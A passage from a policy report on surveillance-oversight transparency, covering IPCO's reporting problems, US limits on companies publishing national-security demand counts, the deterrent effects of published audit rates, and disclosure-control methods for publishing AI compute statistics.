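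The 2025 report gave the public an idea of how many storage devices GCHQ might have lost for the first time. Cybernews' *The UK’s spy agency struggles to locate thousands of USB sticks* quotes IPCO's explanation that the figure, which is in the thousands, is a maximum. It covers devices GCHQ "cannot immediately locate", and GCHQ has yet to establish how many are actually lost. TechRadar's *GCHQ has apparently lost thousands of storage devices in recent years* quotes the inspectors' disappointment at how long the investigation has taken.

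A GCHQ spokesperson said that "all necessary steps to correct this issue have been taken". This is hard to reconcile with IPCO's demand for written progress reports throughout 2026. GCHQ seems to have improved its controls, and it has commissioned a new tracking tool. But three years after the inspectors first asked, nobody can say how many devices are gone or what was on them.

IPCO got faster results with urgent requests for communications data. Police can grade an application so that IPCO's officials must deal with it within six working hours. The share of applications with this grade more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, when it reached 25 per cent. Inspectors found that some authorities were misusing the grade. After IPCO raised this with the police, the share fell to 18 per cent by November. IPCO handles these applications itself, so it could see the misuse and measure the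 improvement month by month.

After another finding, the government changed the rule concerned. Public authorities were instructed in an official code not to invite phone and internet companies to hand over communications data voluntarily under exemptions in data protection law. In 2023 inspectors found that MI5 had arrangements with companies that were, at least in part, telecoms operators. GCHQ interpreted the code as MI5 did. The agencies argued that no exemption was necessary because the laws allowing companies to share data with them are public, so customers could expect it.

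Leveson called this argument "wholly unrealistic", because few customers read such legislation, and ruled that both agencies had made an error. But he accepted that they often couldn't know in advance whether a company's data fell under the rule, which made it unworkable if applied strictly. The government removed the paragraph from the new code, which took effect on 6 June 2025, so the agencies no longer had to give up the practice to comply with the code.

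### Late publication

The reports on 2017 to 2024 came out between eleven and a half and nearly seventeen months after the end of the year each covered, according to the dates on IPCO's *Annual Reports* web page. The report on 2023 took longest, and IPCO (2025) apologised for the delay in its spring newsletter. Section 234 sets no fixed date for publication, whereas ODNI must publish its statistics in April.

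The government opened a public consultation on the new version of the code in October 2024. Because the annual reports were delayed, members of the public who responded could not have learned from them that the agencies had already broken the rule the government proposed to delete. Leveson first described his disagreement with MI5 in the report on 2023, which came out on 22 May 2025, two weeks before the new code took effect. His full reasoning followed in December 2025.

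IPCO has responded by writing a shorter report. It replaced the separate chapters on each type of authority with chapters on the year's main themes, partly because staff concluded that repetition was putting readers off. The report on 2025 appeared ten months after the end of the year, the fastest so far. But readers now learn less about authorities where inspectors found nothing they thought worth reporting. For example, IPCO covers the results of its 143 inspections of councils and miscellaneous public bodies in a single sentence.

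### An office that inspects its own approvals

IPCO's judges approve warrants, and its officials approve requests for communications data. Its inspectors then check how the authorities used both, so an inspector who thinks a warrant should never have gone ahead is also criticising a colleague's decision. The officials who approve data requests worked for a separate body until it merged with IPCO in March 2024.

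The error statistics do little to resolve this, because they have no category for a request that IPCO should have refused. IPCO attributes 1,723 of the 1,730 communications-data errors to applicants, to the specialist staff who pass on their requests, or to companies, and the other seven to "workflow".

IPCO argues that its functions support one another and that the merger has not lowered its standards. This argument has some merit, because IPCO is building a system that lets judges mark a warrant for inspectors to examine later, which would be harder if judges and inspectors worked for separate organisations. IPCO also cites the number of applications it returns as evidence of careful scrutiny.

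Courts provide an outside check in some cases. When the National Crime Agency obtained a warrant to hack EncroChat, an encrypted phone network, challengers argued that the agency needed a different kind of warrant. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled for the agency, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. Most surveillance, however, never becomes public as this operation did.

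### Figures that do not agree

IPCO found that some authorities had counted authorisations twice or reported them inconsistently in 2022 and 2023. Its 2024 report gives corrected totals without the old ones, so readers need the earlier reports to see how much the totals changed.

Some of the remaining figures are implausible. The number of communications-data authorisations rose by 8 per cent in 2024, but the number for preventing or detecting crime, by far the most common purpose, fell by 15 per cent. For 2023, the counts for each purpose add up to 66,000 more than the total number of authorisations, which is possible because one authorisation can have several purposes. For 2024, they add up to almost 12,000 fewer, which should be impossible if every authorisation has at least one purpose. The apparent fall in crime-related authorisations is therefore more likely to result from how authorities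 filled in their returns than from a change in policing.

IPCO's figures also contain smaller discrepancies. It gives both 11 and 13 as the number of requests to identify journalists' sources from communications data. It gives 89 warrants for one type of bulk dataset in a table and 98 in a chart, probably because someone swapped the digits. When arguing for more money, it says that communications-data applications have grown by 31.5 per cent since 2020, but its own annual figures show 45 per cent. Its *Correspondence* page also carries an apology for a chart covering May to July 2025 that left out so many applications that the total was far too low.

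IPCO warns that the authorities' returns vary in quality. It considers the figures from its own case system more reliable, and those show a steady rise, from 226,383 applications in 2020 to 329,098 in 2024. Using these figures is reasonable for showing the trend, but they leave out most national-security requests and the urgent ones that police approve themselves, so they can't replace the returns. None of the mistakes suggests an attempt to mislead, and the one about growth weakened IPCO's own case for funding.

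### Secret notices to companies

The Home Secretary can issue a technical capability notice, which requires a phone or internet company to maintain the technical means to comply with future warrants. A national security notice can require a company to take other steps that a minister considers necessary. A judicial commissioner must approve both kinds of notice, but IPCO's statistics contain no count of either.

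IPCO will not confirm or deny that any national security notices exist. It states only that the agencies and the Home Office have suitable policies for "any such notices". It also reports no breaches of the safeguards on the intelligence agencies' power to keep datasets containing health records, but can't disclose whether anyone has used the power. Readers have to take these assurances on trust because they can't tell whether the inspectors checked many cases or none.

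One dispute became partly public in April 2025, when the Investigatory Powers Tribunal confirmed that Apple had brought a claim over the power to issue technical capability notices. Leveson welcomed the disclosure. He also objected to the press calling such a capability a "backdoor", because officials would still need separate authorisation to obtain anyone's data. That is a fair point about the law, but it doesn't address the worry that criminals or foreign spies could exploit the same capability. Leveson's office also approves these notices, so it is awkward for him to defend them in public while the details remain secret.

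Since October 2024, the law has required ministers to renew each notice every two years. IPCO expects this to improve its oversight, because old notices would not otherwise come to its attention. A yearly count of notices, without company names, would give the public some idea of how common they are.

### Who writes the reports and who can censor them

In both countries, the executive makes the final decision on what to publish. ODNI compiles the American statistics from the agencies' own figures, and its Director oversees those agencies. In Britain, however, a judge from outside the agencies writes the first draft, and he can say in his own words that a minister's decision was wrong or a department's planning unacceptable. A Prime Minister who wanted to remove the criticism would have to consult him first and tell Parliament that something had been left out. American inspectors also publish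 critical reviews, such as the Justice Department inspector general's on FBI searches, but no single independent American office reports every year on all the main covert powers.

American officials have less choice about which statistics to report. Congress has listed the figures that the Director must publish, while IPCO refers to "the statistics we have chosen to publish". The FISA Court's published opinions set out its legal reasoning at length, whereas the British reports only summarise the disputes that the Commissioner selects.

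Outsiders can also press harder for documents in the United States than in Britain. EPIC could at least sue under the Freedom of Information Act for the secret ruling of March 2026. In Britain, a 2024 law gave IPCO's material an absolute exemption from the equivalent Act. Leveson says he still intends to be as open as he can, but a less open successor could use the exemption to refuse every request.

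He also depends on the government for money. The Home Secretary sets IPCO's budget, and the Home Office is one of the departments that IPCO inspects. The budget fell by about 4 per cent to £15.31 million for 2025/26. Leveson warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections. Jarvis (2026) called the office's work "essential" in *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*.

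The Commissioner can report on a single case outside the yearly cycle. After a long investigation into Agent X, an MI5 informant, he sent a secret version of his findings to the Prime Minister, the Home Secretary, the High Court and the head of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal on 6 July 2026. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, the public can read an open version. The secret version went to judges as well as ministers, unlike Leveson's separate letters to the Prime Minister.

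## Whether published figures help people evade monitoring

ODNI and IPCO publish national totals. The US government is much more guarded about how many demands each company receives, because it believes that spies and terrorists would use those figures to choose which services to avoid. Twitter sued over this secrecy in 2014, and the case is the fullest public test of the claim that published figures help people evade monitoring.

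### What companies may publish

Until 2014 the government classified all figures on the national-security demands that a company received. After the Snowden disclosures, companies pressed for more openness, and according to Alston & Bird, litigation before the FISA Court helped win them the right to publish some of this information. Officials first allowed companies to report the figures in broad ranges, and the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 put an expanded version of the scheme into law at 50 U.S.C. § 1874.

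A company under a secrecy order can choose one of four formats, set out in the text on FindLaw:

| Frequency | Width of band | What the company counts separately | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly | 1,000 | National security letters, FISA orders for content, and FISA orders for other data (the last partly split by legal power) | Letters: the previous 180 days. FISA orders: a 180-day period that ended at least 180 days earlier |
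| Half-yearly | 500 | The same three categories, without the split | The same |
| Half-yearly | 250 | Nothing: all demands go into one total | The previous 180 days |
| Yearly | 100 | Nothing: all demands go into one total | A year that ended at least a year earlier |

In each category the company can also report, in a band, how many customer accounts or other identifiers the demands named. Under the two formats with the widest bands, a company that receives its first FISA order about a particular service must leave that order out of its figures for 540 days, or about 18 months. The narrower bands carry other restrictions. A company that uses bands of 250 can't separate letters from court orders, and one that uses bands of 100 must publish figures that are between one and two years old.

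The lowest band always starts at zero, so under the second format, a company that received no letters and one that received 400 both report 0 to 499. The appeal ruling in Twitter's case, *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023), gives the example of a company with one order for content, three orders for other data and no letters. It would report 0 to 499 three times and could not legally say that it had received no letters.

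Most companies probably always fall in the lowest band. The FBI issued 8,865 letters in 2025, or about 4,430 per half-year on average, so at most eight companies could have received 500 or more in an average half-year. Every other recipient would publish the same band for letters, whatever its true number was.

Some companies have nevertheless reported zero. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Barr* (2020), a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California took note of reports in which Adobe, Cisco, Automattic, Wickr and Nest each said it had received no national-security demands in at least one period. She did not rule on whether the statements were true. Section 1874 applies to companies under a secrecy order, and a company that has never received a demand is not under one.

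Including zero in the 0 to 499 band is meant to hide whether a company has received any demands. This protection is weaker if companies with no demands usually say so, because readers can then suspect that a company reporting the band has received at least one. The band still hides whether the company received one or 499, and in which recent period.

### What Twitter wanted to publish

On 1 April 2014 Twitter sent the FBI a two-page draft report on the demands it had received in the second half of 2013. Twitter wanted to give exact numbers, including zero where true. It also wanted to give ranges of 100 for each kind of demand, starting at 1 to 99, and ranges of 25 for the total, starting at 1 to 24. The draft compared Twitter's figures with those of Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo.

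The FBI replied in September that the figures were classified. It would let Twitter tell its users that "only an infinitesimally small percentage" of them were affected, but would not let it give the actual percentage. Twitter sued the next month.

The government's public case rested mainly on a written statement by Jay Tabb, who headed the FBI's National Security Branch. He argued that exact figures would reveal three things about a service. A rise or fall would show whether investigators were giving it more or less attention. Separate figures for content and other data would show what kind of information they were collecting. A figure of zero, or the first figure above zero, would show whether and when they had started using a particular power there.

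Tabb added that if Twitter won, other companies would publish similar figures, and an adversary could combine them to compare services. The bands were supposed to block these inferences. Their width hides changes over time, starting them at zero hides whether investigators are collecting anything, and requiring a band for every kind of demand hides which kinds investigators use.

Twitter replied that it wanted to publish only totals. Its complaint, Twitter (2016), stressed that the draft contained no details of any specific order. Twitter also argued that the broad bands forced it to mislead users, who might think surveillance was far more common than it was, and that the government had offered no specific evidence of harm.

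The two sides were partly talking about different readers. For an ordinary user, the share of accounts under surveillance is a reasonable guide to the risk of being monitored. Even 499 accounts would be about one in 600,000 on a service with 300 million users. That share tells a foreign spy little, because investigators don't pick accounts at random. He wants to know whether investigators are monitoring anyone on the service, so learning whether the count is zero or one helps him more than learning whether it is 100 or 400.

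But even a zero would not guarantee the spy's safety, because it would show only that investigators made no demands in a past period, and they could make one tomorrow. The government's argument therefore depends on the spy gaining some time, after he moves to a service that reports few or no demands, before anyone discovers his new account. This is plausible, but the public statements don't show how often it happens or how long the advantage lasts.

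### What the judges saw

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Sessions* (2017), the US District Court for the Northern District of California initially refused to rule for the government because an earlier FBI official's statements, one public and one sealed, were too general. The official didn't consider the size of Twitter's user base or the number of demands, and relied on what the judge called a "seemingly boilerplate" account of how harmless facts can combine into a revealing picture.

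She also noted that the government had published its national totals for 2013, which were once Top Secret, and had not claimed that this caused the "exceptionally grave damage" implied by that label. This is good evidence that officials can overestimate the danger of publishing a figure, but weaker evidence about Twitter's figures, because people can't use a national total to work out which service to avoid.

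The judge changed her mind after reading more sealed evidence. When Twitter asked for access to the first sealed statement, the government opposed the request with a second, which explained the danger in far more detail. She ruled for the government in 2020, after a third sealed statement, and accepted that totals alone could cause grave harm even years after the period they covered.

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision on 6 March 2023. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test for a restriction on speech, which requires the government to show that the restriction serves a compelling interest and is narrowly designed to do so. But the judges gave weight to the FBI's assessment of the facts, as courts usually do on national security. They concluded that Twitter's figures could help adversaries work out which channels to use or avoid.

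The public can read Tabb's general reasoning but not the examples behind it. Bress, writing for himself and another judge, stated that their analysis "depends principally on" the sealed material. Twitter's lead lawyer could not respond to that material because the government decided that he had no "need to know" its contents, even though he had passed the background check for a security clearance.

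VanDyke, the third judge, thought Tabb's public statement was enough on its own, given how much weight courts owe the government's judgment. His reasoning is easier for outsiders to follow, but it relies more on deference than on proof. In the public statement, Tabb predicts what adversaries "reasonably can be expected" to do but describes no case in which an adversary changed services because of a published figure. EFF, which supported Twitter in court, called the decision "disappointing" and "dangerous".

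X Corp., formerly Twitter, asked the Supreme Court to review the case. The government opposed the request in *X Corp. v. Garland* (Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, 2024), and the Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. PolicyRisk's copy of the US Code, *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders*, updated in April 2026, still has the same four formats.

The ruling is reasonable evidence that publishing figures for a single service can be harmful, because four judges accepted the claim, one of them after initial scepticism, and three of the four relied on details the public can't see. It is much weaker evidence for keeping national figures secret. The government publishes exact national totals for letters and orders every year, which implies that it thinks adversaries gain little from them.

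### When a published detection rate deters

Twitter's case was about people who might move to another service. A published figure can also affect someone deciding whether to obey a reporting duty, and in that situation it can help the government.

Suppose a firm must report an activity and is thinking of concealing it. In the simplest economic model, the firm conceals the activity if the gain is greater than the perceived chance of detection multiplied by the penalty:

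*G* > *p* × *F*

Here *G* is the gain from concealment, *p* is the firm's estimate of its chance of detection, and *F* is the penalty. If the gain is 10 million dollars and the penalty is 100 million, the break-even chance is 10 ÷ 100, or 10 per cent. A firm conceals the activity if it thinks its chance of detection is below 10 per cent, and reports it if it thinks the chance is higher.

Now take two firms with the same gain and penalty but different beliefs. The first thinks the chance is 5 per cent, so it expects a penalty of 5 million and conceals. The second thinks it is 20 per cent, expects a penalty of 20 million and reports. If the government publishes the true rate and both firms believe it, the outcome depends on which side of 10 per cent the rate falls:

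| What the government publishes | Expected penalty | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 million for the first firm, 20 million for the second | Conceals | Reports |
| A rate of 12 per cent | 12 million for both | Reports | Reports |
| A rate of 6 per cent | 6 million for both | Conceals | Conceals |

If the published figure is 12 per cent, it deters the first firm and the second keeps obeying the law. If it is 6 per cent, the first firm is not deterred and the second stops obeying, because it had complied only while it overestimated the government's monitoring. Secrecy therefore helps a weak enforcer that firms overestimate, while publication helps a strong one that they underestimate.

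Firms differ in what they stand to gain from concealment, so publishing a detection rate that persuades some to report can lead others to conceal. A third firm, with a gain of 15 million, has a break-even chance of 15 per cent. It would report if it believed the chance of detection was 20 per cent, but conceal after reading that the true rate was 12 per cent. Whether publication helps overall depends on how many firms are in each position, which the government usually doesn't know.

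The model also assumes that a firm caught by officials keeps its gain. If the firm also had to give up the gain, the break-even chance would fall from 10 per cent to 10 ÷ 110, or about 9 per cent, and both published rates would have the same effect as before.

A bigger difficulty is that governments can seldom publish a true detection rate, because they don't know how much they have missed. An agency that uncovers six concealed activities has a detection rate of 12 per cent if there were 50 in all and 6 per cent if there were 100. In the example, the higher rate deters both firms and the lower rate deters neither, but the published count is six either way, so a firm reading it would still have to guess the rate.

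Agencies can't solve the problem by publishing only when the figures are impressive, because firms would assume that enforcement had weakened when publication stopped. A legal duty to publish every year removes that signal but also exposes bad years. A government with a low rate then has to improve its enforcement, raise the penalty or accept more concealment. In the example, doubling the penalty to 200 million would lower the break-even chance to 5 per cent, so the published rate of 6 per cent would deter both firms.

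### Experiments with audit rates

Economists have tested these ideas mainly on taxpayers. In 2009, James Alm, Betty Jackson and Michael McKee published *Getting the Word Out*, which describes laboratory experiments in which participants earned income and chose how much of it to declare. They concluded that a tax agency would benefit from announcing its audit rates in advance, as long as people believed the announcement. But participants in such experiments play for small sums and have no accountants to advise them.

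Tests on real taxpayers have given more mixed results. In 1995 the state of Minnesota told 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers by letter that it would closely examine their next returns. Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian reported in 2001 that low- and middle-income taxpayers who got the letter then declared more than similar taxpayers who did not, but high-income taxpayers declared less. The economists suggested that wealthy taxpayers and their advisers may treat an audit as a negotiation and start with a low offer.

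In 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues reported results from Denmark that were closer to the model. The tax authority sent some taxpayers a letter saying it would certainly audit them, and others a letter saying it would audit half of their group. Both letters led people to declare more income, and the threat of a certain audit had the larger effect. Neither study shows what happens when an agency reveals a low audit rate, because people in both were told to expect far more auditing than they normally face.

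In a more relevant experiment, described in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), Marcelo Bergolo and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to more than 20,000 firms. Some letters gave a true estimate of the firm's chance of an audit. The estimates came from random samples of similar firms, so comparable firms received different figures by chance.

Firms that received letters about audits paid more tax, but those told that their chance of an audit was high did not pay noticeably more than those told it was low. The economists' survey showed that firms usually greatly overestimated this chance. According to the model, an accurate figure should have made many of them less careful, like the second firm in the example. The economists concluded that the letters worked by frightening firms, not by helping them calculate their risk.

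This suggests that publishing a modest rate does less damage than the model predicts. But a firm that receives a letter from the tax authority learns that officials have its address and may be watching it, which it wouldn't learn from a figure in an annual report. The firms in Uruguay were also mostly small or medium-sized. A large company with a legal department is more likely to do the calculation, and the behavior of wealthy taxpayers in Minnesota suggests that well-advised people may respond differently.

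### What tax authorities publish and what they keep secret

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long published how many returns it audits each year and at what rate, broken down by income, but it keeps secret the formula that scores returns for possible audit. Under section 6103 of the tax code, no law requires the agency to disclose its selection standards if the Treasury determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

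Published audit rates are low. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, reported in 2022 that the share of individual tax returns audited had fallen from 0.9 per cent for 2010 to 0.25 per cent for 2019. If audits were the only way to catch tax evaders, the model would predict that almost everyone who could gain from cheating would cheat.

Most wage earners declare their wages in full, probably mainly because their employers also report them to the IRS. IRS computers compare the two figures without an audit. The IRS estimates that taxpayers fail to declare about 1 per cent of wages but more than half of the income that nobody else reports, such as cash earnings from a small business.

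Both kinds of taxpayer can read the same audit statistics, so the large difference between them comes from what officials can check. Taxpayers know this from their own affairs, and a cash business knows without reading an annual report that no employer reports its takings. An agency that hid its audit rate but had no second source of information would still be easy to deceive.

The tax system shows that an agency can publish how much checking it does without revealing how it chooses whom to check. But nobody has measured how much tax the IRS would collect if its audit rates were secret, so we can't conclude that publishing them is harmless. The tax system also differs from Twitter's case because a taxpayer who dislikes the audit rate can't easily switch to another tax authority, while someone who dislikes the surveillance of one messaging service can switch to another in minutes.

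### Which details raise the risk

A figure is useful to an evader when it helps him find a place, a time or a type of activity with a lower chance of detection than average. Figures for individual providers do this most directly. Suppose officials detect 20 per cent of concealed activities at one provider and 4 per cent at another, and the two have equal numbers of them. The combined rate is 12 per cent, which would deter a firm with a break-even chance of 10 per cent. If the government published both rates, the same firm could move to the second provider and conceal its activity there. A breakdown by region or by type of record could have the same effect. (Figures for individual providers can also expose business information, which is a separate problem.)

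Publishing selection rules is more dangerous than publishing any rate. An audit rate of 12 per cent leaves every firm with some reason to worry, but if officials published a rule that they check only activities above a certain size, everyone below it would know they were safe. Publishing the criteria in general terms, such as "size and past compliance", reveals much less than publishing the cut-off or the weight of each factor.

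Recent figures carry more risk than old ones because officials can change their priorities. A count from last month may describe an operation still under way, while one from two years ago describes choices that investigators may since have reversed. Section 1874 follows this logic by requiring its longest delay, 540 days, for the first FISA order about a service, when an adversary has the most to learn. Delay does not help if officials have never been able to monitor some kind of activity, because an adversary can learn as much from an old count of zero as from a new one.

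Delay also weakens oversight. The 2024 renewal of Section 702 lasted only two years, so a figure published two years late could have come too late for the debate over the next renewal. Publishing an annual national total a few months after the year ends is a sensible compromise, and ODNI's April deadline is close to that.

Bands protect small numbers well but can hide large changes. A company whose letters rise from 20 to 480 in a half-year, a 24-fold increase, stays in the band 0 to 499. If the count rises from 480 to 520, the company moves to the next band, and readers may wrongly suspect a large increase. Bands make more sense for a single company or a rare type of demand than for a national total in the thousands, where readers can seldom identify anyone from the exact number.

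The hardest figures to publish are those that reveal gaps in coverage, such as a kind of record that officials never receive or a group of providers that they never inspect. These figures would help an evader, but legislators can't close a gap they don't know about. One solution is to tell a legislative committee in confidence and publish the gap once officials have closed it. Disclosure of the FBI's participants filter followed roughly that order, with the FISA Court's account coming out seven months after the FBI had switched the filter off. This only works if someone sets a publication date, since an agency that never closes the gap could otherwise keep it secret for good.

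## Whether published figures reveal commercial secrets

A published total that wouldn't help anyone evade monitoring can still help a competitor, which can subtract its own compute from the total to estimate how much its rivals have used. Statistical offices have long faced this problem, because they publish totals for industries in which a few companies do most of the business. Statisticians have developed rules for dealing with it, which they call disclosure control. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), which the European Union helped to fund, covers these rules.

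A published total can reveal one company's figures even when many companies contribute to it. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to protecting tables of business figures, gives the example of a region with 51 mining companies, one of which accounts for 99 per cent of the turnover. Anyone who knows the region can treat the total as that company's turnover. The guide warns that a company whose figures are exposed this way may give false numbers in the next survey or refuse to answer it. A government that relies on companies to report their compute would face the same risk.

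### Who owns AI compute

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, publishes the most detailed public estimates. According to its *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25 per cent, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips.

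Companies that own AI computing hardware often rent it to others. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the leading developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, while Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google.

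A government therefore has to protect customers as well as the companies that file the reports. Suppose Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave each report one large training run in the same quarter. The total would combine reports from three companies, but all three runs could be OpenAI's.

### Three rules for withholding a total

Under the minimum-contributor rule, an agency withholds a total if fewer than a set number of companies, usually three, contributed to it. With one contributor, the total is that company's figure, and with two, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. With three, a company that does this learns only the sum of the other two figures, unless it already knows one of them.

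The dominance rule covers the mining example. An agency withholds a total if the largest *n* contributors account for more than *k* per cent of it. If *n* is 1 and *k* is 90, no company can account for more than 90 per cent of a published total. But with *n* set to 1, the rule doesn't account for what the second-largest company knows. In sdcTools' example, the total is 100,000 and the two largest companies contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The total can be published because the largest company contributes only half of it. The second-largest can then subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that its rival contributed at most 51,000, which is only 2 per cent above the true figure.

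The p-per-cent rule deals with this directly. If *X* is the total and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two largest contributions, an agency withholds the total when

*X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ < (*p* ÷ 100) × *x*₁

The left side is what remains of the total after removing the two largest companies' figures. It is also the error in the second-largest company's estimate of the largest company's figure. When the second-largest company subtracts its own figure from the total, it is left with the largest company's figure plus those of the smaller companies. No other single company can estimate a rival's figure more closely in percentage terms. The largest company's estimate of the second-largest company's figure is off by the same amount, but that amount is a bigger share of a smaller figure.

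Here are two cases with four companies each, a total of 100 and *p* set at 20:

| Shares | Left after removing the two largest | 20 per cent of the largest | Second company's estimate of the largest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 15, 5 | 20 | 10 | 70, which is 40 per cent too high | Publish |
| 60, 35, 4, 1 | 5 | 12 | 65, which is 8 per cent too high | Withhold |

Both totals satisfy the minimum-contributor rule, and no company accounts for 90 per cent of either. The second case fails only under the p-per-cent rule or a dominance rule that counts the two largest companies together.

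On Epoch's estimates, a worldwide total for AI compute would easily pass the test. Google is the largest owner, with about 25 per cent, so the second-largest can't have more than that. Removing both leaves at least 50 per cent of the total, and the minimum is 5 per cent. Even a total for the five big American companies would leave at least 21 per cent of worldwide compute. Concentrated ownership is therefore a poor argument against publishing one national total for capacity, but a much better one against publishing narrower figures, such as the compute used in the largest training runs of a single quarter, to which only two or three developers may have contributed.

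### What competitors know already

sdcTools says it is essential to keep the value of *p* secret. In the first case above, the second company knows that its rival has at most 70. If it also knows that the agency publishes only when the remainder is at least 20 per cent of the largest contribution, it can infer that 1.2 times its rival's figure is no more than 70. That lowers the upper limit to about 58, or 17 per cent above the true figure of 50, so publishing the value of *p* has defeated the protection it was meant to give. A government can tell the public which rule it uses, but not the exact setting.

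The rule also gives less protection when a company has outside knowledge. In the first case, if the second company can already estimate the small companies' combined figure to within 25 per cent, it would put that figure between 15 and 25. It can then subtract this from 70 and conclude that its rival has between 45 and 55, which is within 10 per cent of the true figure. Statisticians adjust for this with the prior-posterior rule, under which an agency withholds a total if the remainder is less than *p* ÷ *q* times the largest contribution, where *q* is the percentage accuracy of the earlier estimate. Here the limit rises from 10 to (20 ÷ 25) × 50, or 40. The remainder is only 20, so the agency should withhold a total that the simpler rule would allow it to publish.

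Companies in this industry do have such estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* combines chip makers' sales, company disclosures and analysts' figures, and anyone can download the results. Epoch estimates that Google's custom chips are equivalent to almost 4 million H100s, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

This public knowledge can also be an argument for publication. If anyone can already estimate a company's stock of chips to within about a fifth, an official total that allows a similar estimate does little extra harm. Publishing how companies use their chips could reveal more, because outsiders know less about it. Epoch says it can't rank the large owners' three main uses, which are renting chips out, developing models and running their own products. A compute report could also show when a developer trained a model and how much compute the training used, which outsiders can seldom work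 out before the model is released.

### Subtracting one table from another

Two published totals can together reveal a company's figure even if neither does so alone. Of the five big American owners of AI chips, only Meta has no cloud business. Suppose a government published one total for all five and another for those that rent out chips. If the totals were 71 and 60, anyone could subtract to find that Meta's figure was 11.

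Withholding a single number in a table can fail for the same reason. Suppose a country reports 1,000 units of compute, with 700 in the north and 250 in the west, and the agency withholds the figure for the south because only one company operates there. Readers can subtract and get 50. The agency therefore also has to withhold a safe figure to protect the unsafe one, which is called secondary suppression. If it withholds the figure for the west, readers learn only that the two regions add up to 300.

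That still fails if the west also has a single company, because each of the two companies can subtract its own figure from 300 to get the other's. If another table in the report gives the figure for the west, any reader can work out the hidden figure. Statisticians use software to check all the tables together, and this can mean withholding a lot of information. In tests that sdcTools describes, two methods withheld between 4 and 17 per cent of the figures in a set of large tables.

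Readers may be able to narrow down a withheld figure using the published totals. For example, a table might cover two regions and two quarters, with totals of 7 for the north, 3 for the south, 6 for the first quarter and 4 for the second. Even if the agency withholds all four figures behind these totals, the north's figure for the first quarter must be between 3 and 6. It can't exceed the quarter's total of 6, and the south can account for at most 3 of that.

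The agency can publish a rounded figure or a range instead of leaving a blank, but it has to be coarse enough. In the case with shares of 60, 35, 4 and 1, the remainder falls 7 short of the limit, so the published figure must allow for a total as high as 107. Rounding to the nearest 10 allows only for totals between 95 and 105, which is too narrow. A range of 90 to 110 is wide enough, because the second company can then conclude only that its rival has at most 75, which is 25 per cent too high. If it subtracts its own 35 from the middle of the range, it gets 65, which is close to the true 60, but it can't tell how close. Rounded figures may also fail to add up, and agencies can correct this by rounding some up and others down until they do, which statisticians call controlled rounding.

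Delaying publication makes the figures less useful to competitors. A competitor that learns this quarter that someone has started an unusually large training run can change its own plans, but a year later the model will probably be on sale. Delay does less to protect information about a company's total capacity, because the company can use the same chips for years.

An agency can also ask companies for permission to publish. Under the p-per-cent rule, if the largest company agrees, the agency tests the total against the largest company that has not agreed. In European trade statistics, agencies protect only companies that ask for it, because the usual rules would leave too much of the tables blank. According to sdcTools, this approach drew no serious complaints for a long time. It might suit compute reporting, which would involve few enough companies for officials to contact each one. But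 a company that wanted to avoid public attention could block a harmless figure by objecting, so officials would still have to check that the total revealed that company's data.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, adds random noise to published figures. Its guarantee does not depend on guesses about what competitors know. Including or removing one company's data changes the probability of any result the agency might publish by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter and *e* is about 2.72. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

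For a total, the standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The scale of the noise is

*b* = Δ ÷ ε

Here Δ is the largest possible contribution from a single company, and *b* is also the average size of the error. If the agency counts the companies that filed a report, each company adds at most 1 to the count, so with ε at 1 the published count is off by about 1 on average. That error is acceptable in a count of 200 companies.

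In the total of 100, one company contributes 60, so Δ must be at least 60 and, with ε at 1, the average error is at least 60. If the noise scale is exactly 60, the published figure will be off by more than 60 about 37 per cent of the time and negative about 9 per cent of the time. Readers could not use it to tell whether compute had doubled or halved.

Neither of the obvious adjustments solves the problem. Raising ε to 10 cuts the average error to 6, but the guarantee then allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of about 22,000, so it offers very little protection. Capping each company's contribution at 10 also reduces the noise, but it changes the shares of 60, 35, 4 and 1 to 10, 10, 4 and 1, which lowers the total from 100 to 25.

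Differential privacy requires the result to look much the same with or without any one company. The true total here is 100 with the largest company and 40 without it, so an accurate figure would reveal whether that company was included. Privacy losses also add up with repeated publication, so five annual figures with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of 5. The method can therefore protect counts across many companies, but it is unsuitable for total compute in an industry with so few large users.

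### Confidential business figures in US law

Even if a government publishes only safe totals, someone may ask for the companies' individual reports. In the United States, Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial or financial information obtained from others. The Supreme Court decided what "confidential" means after a South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food-stamp payments.

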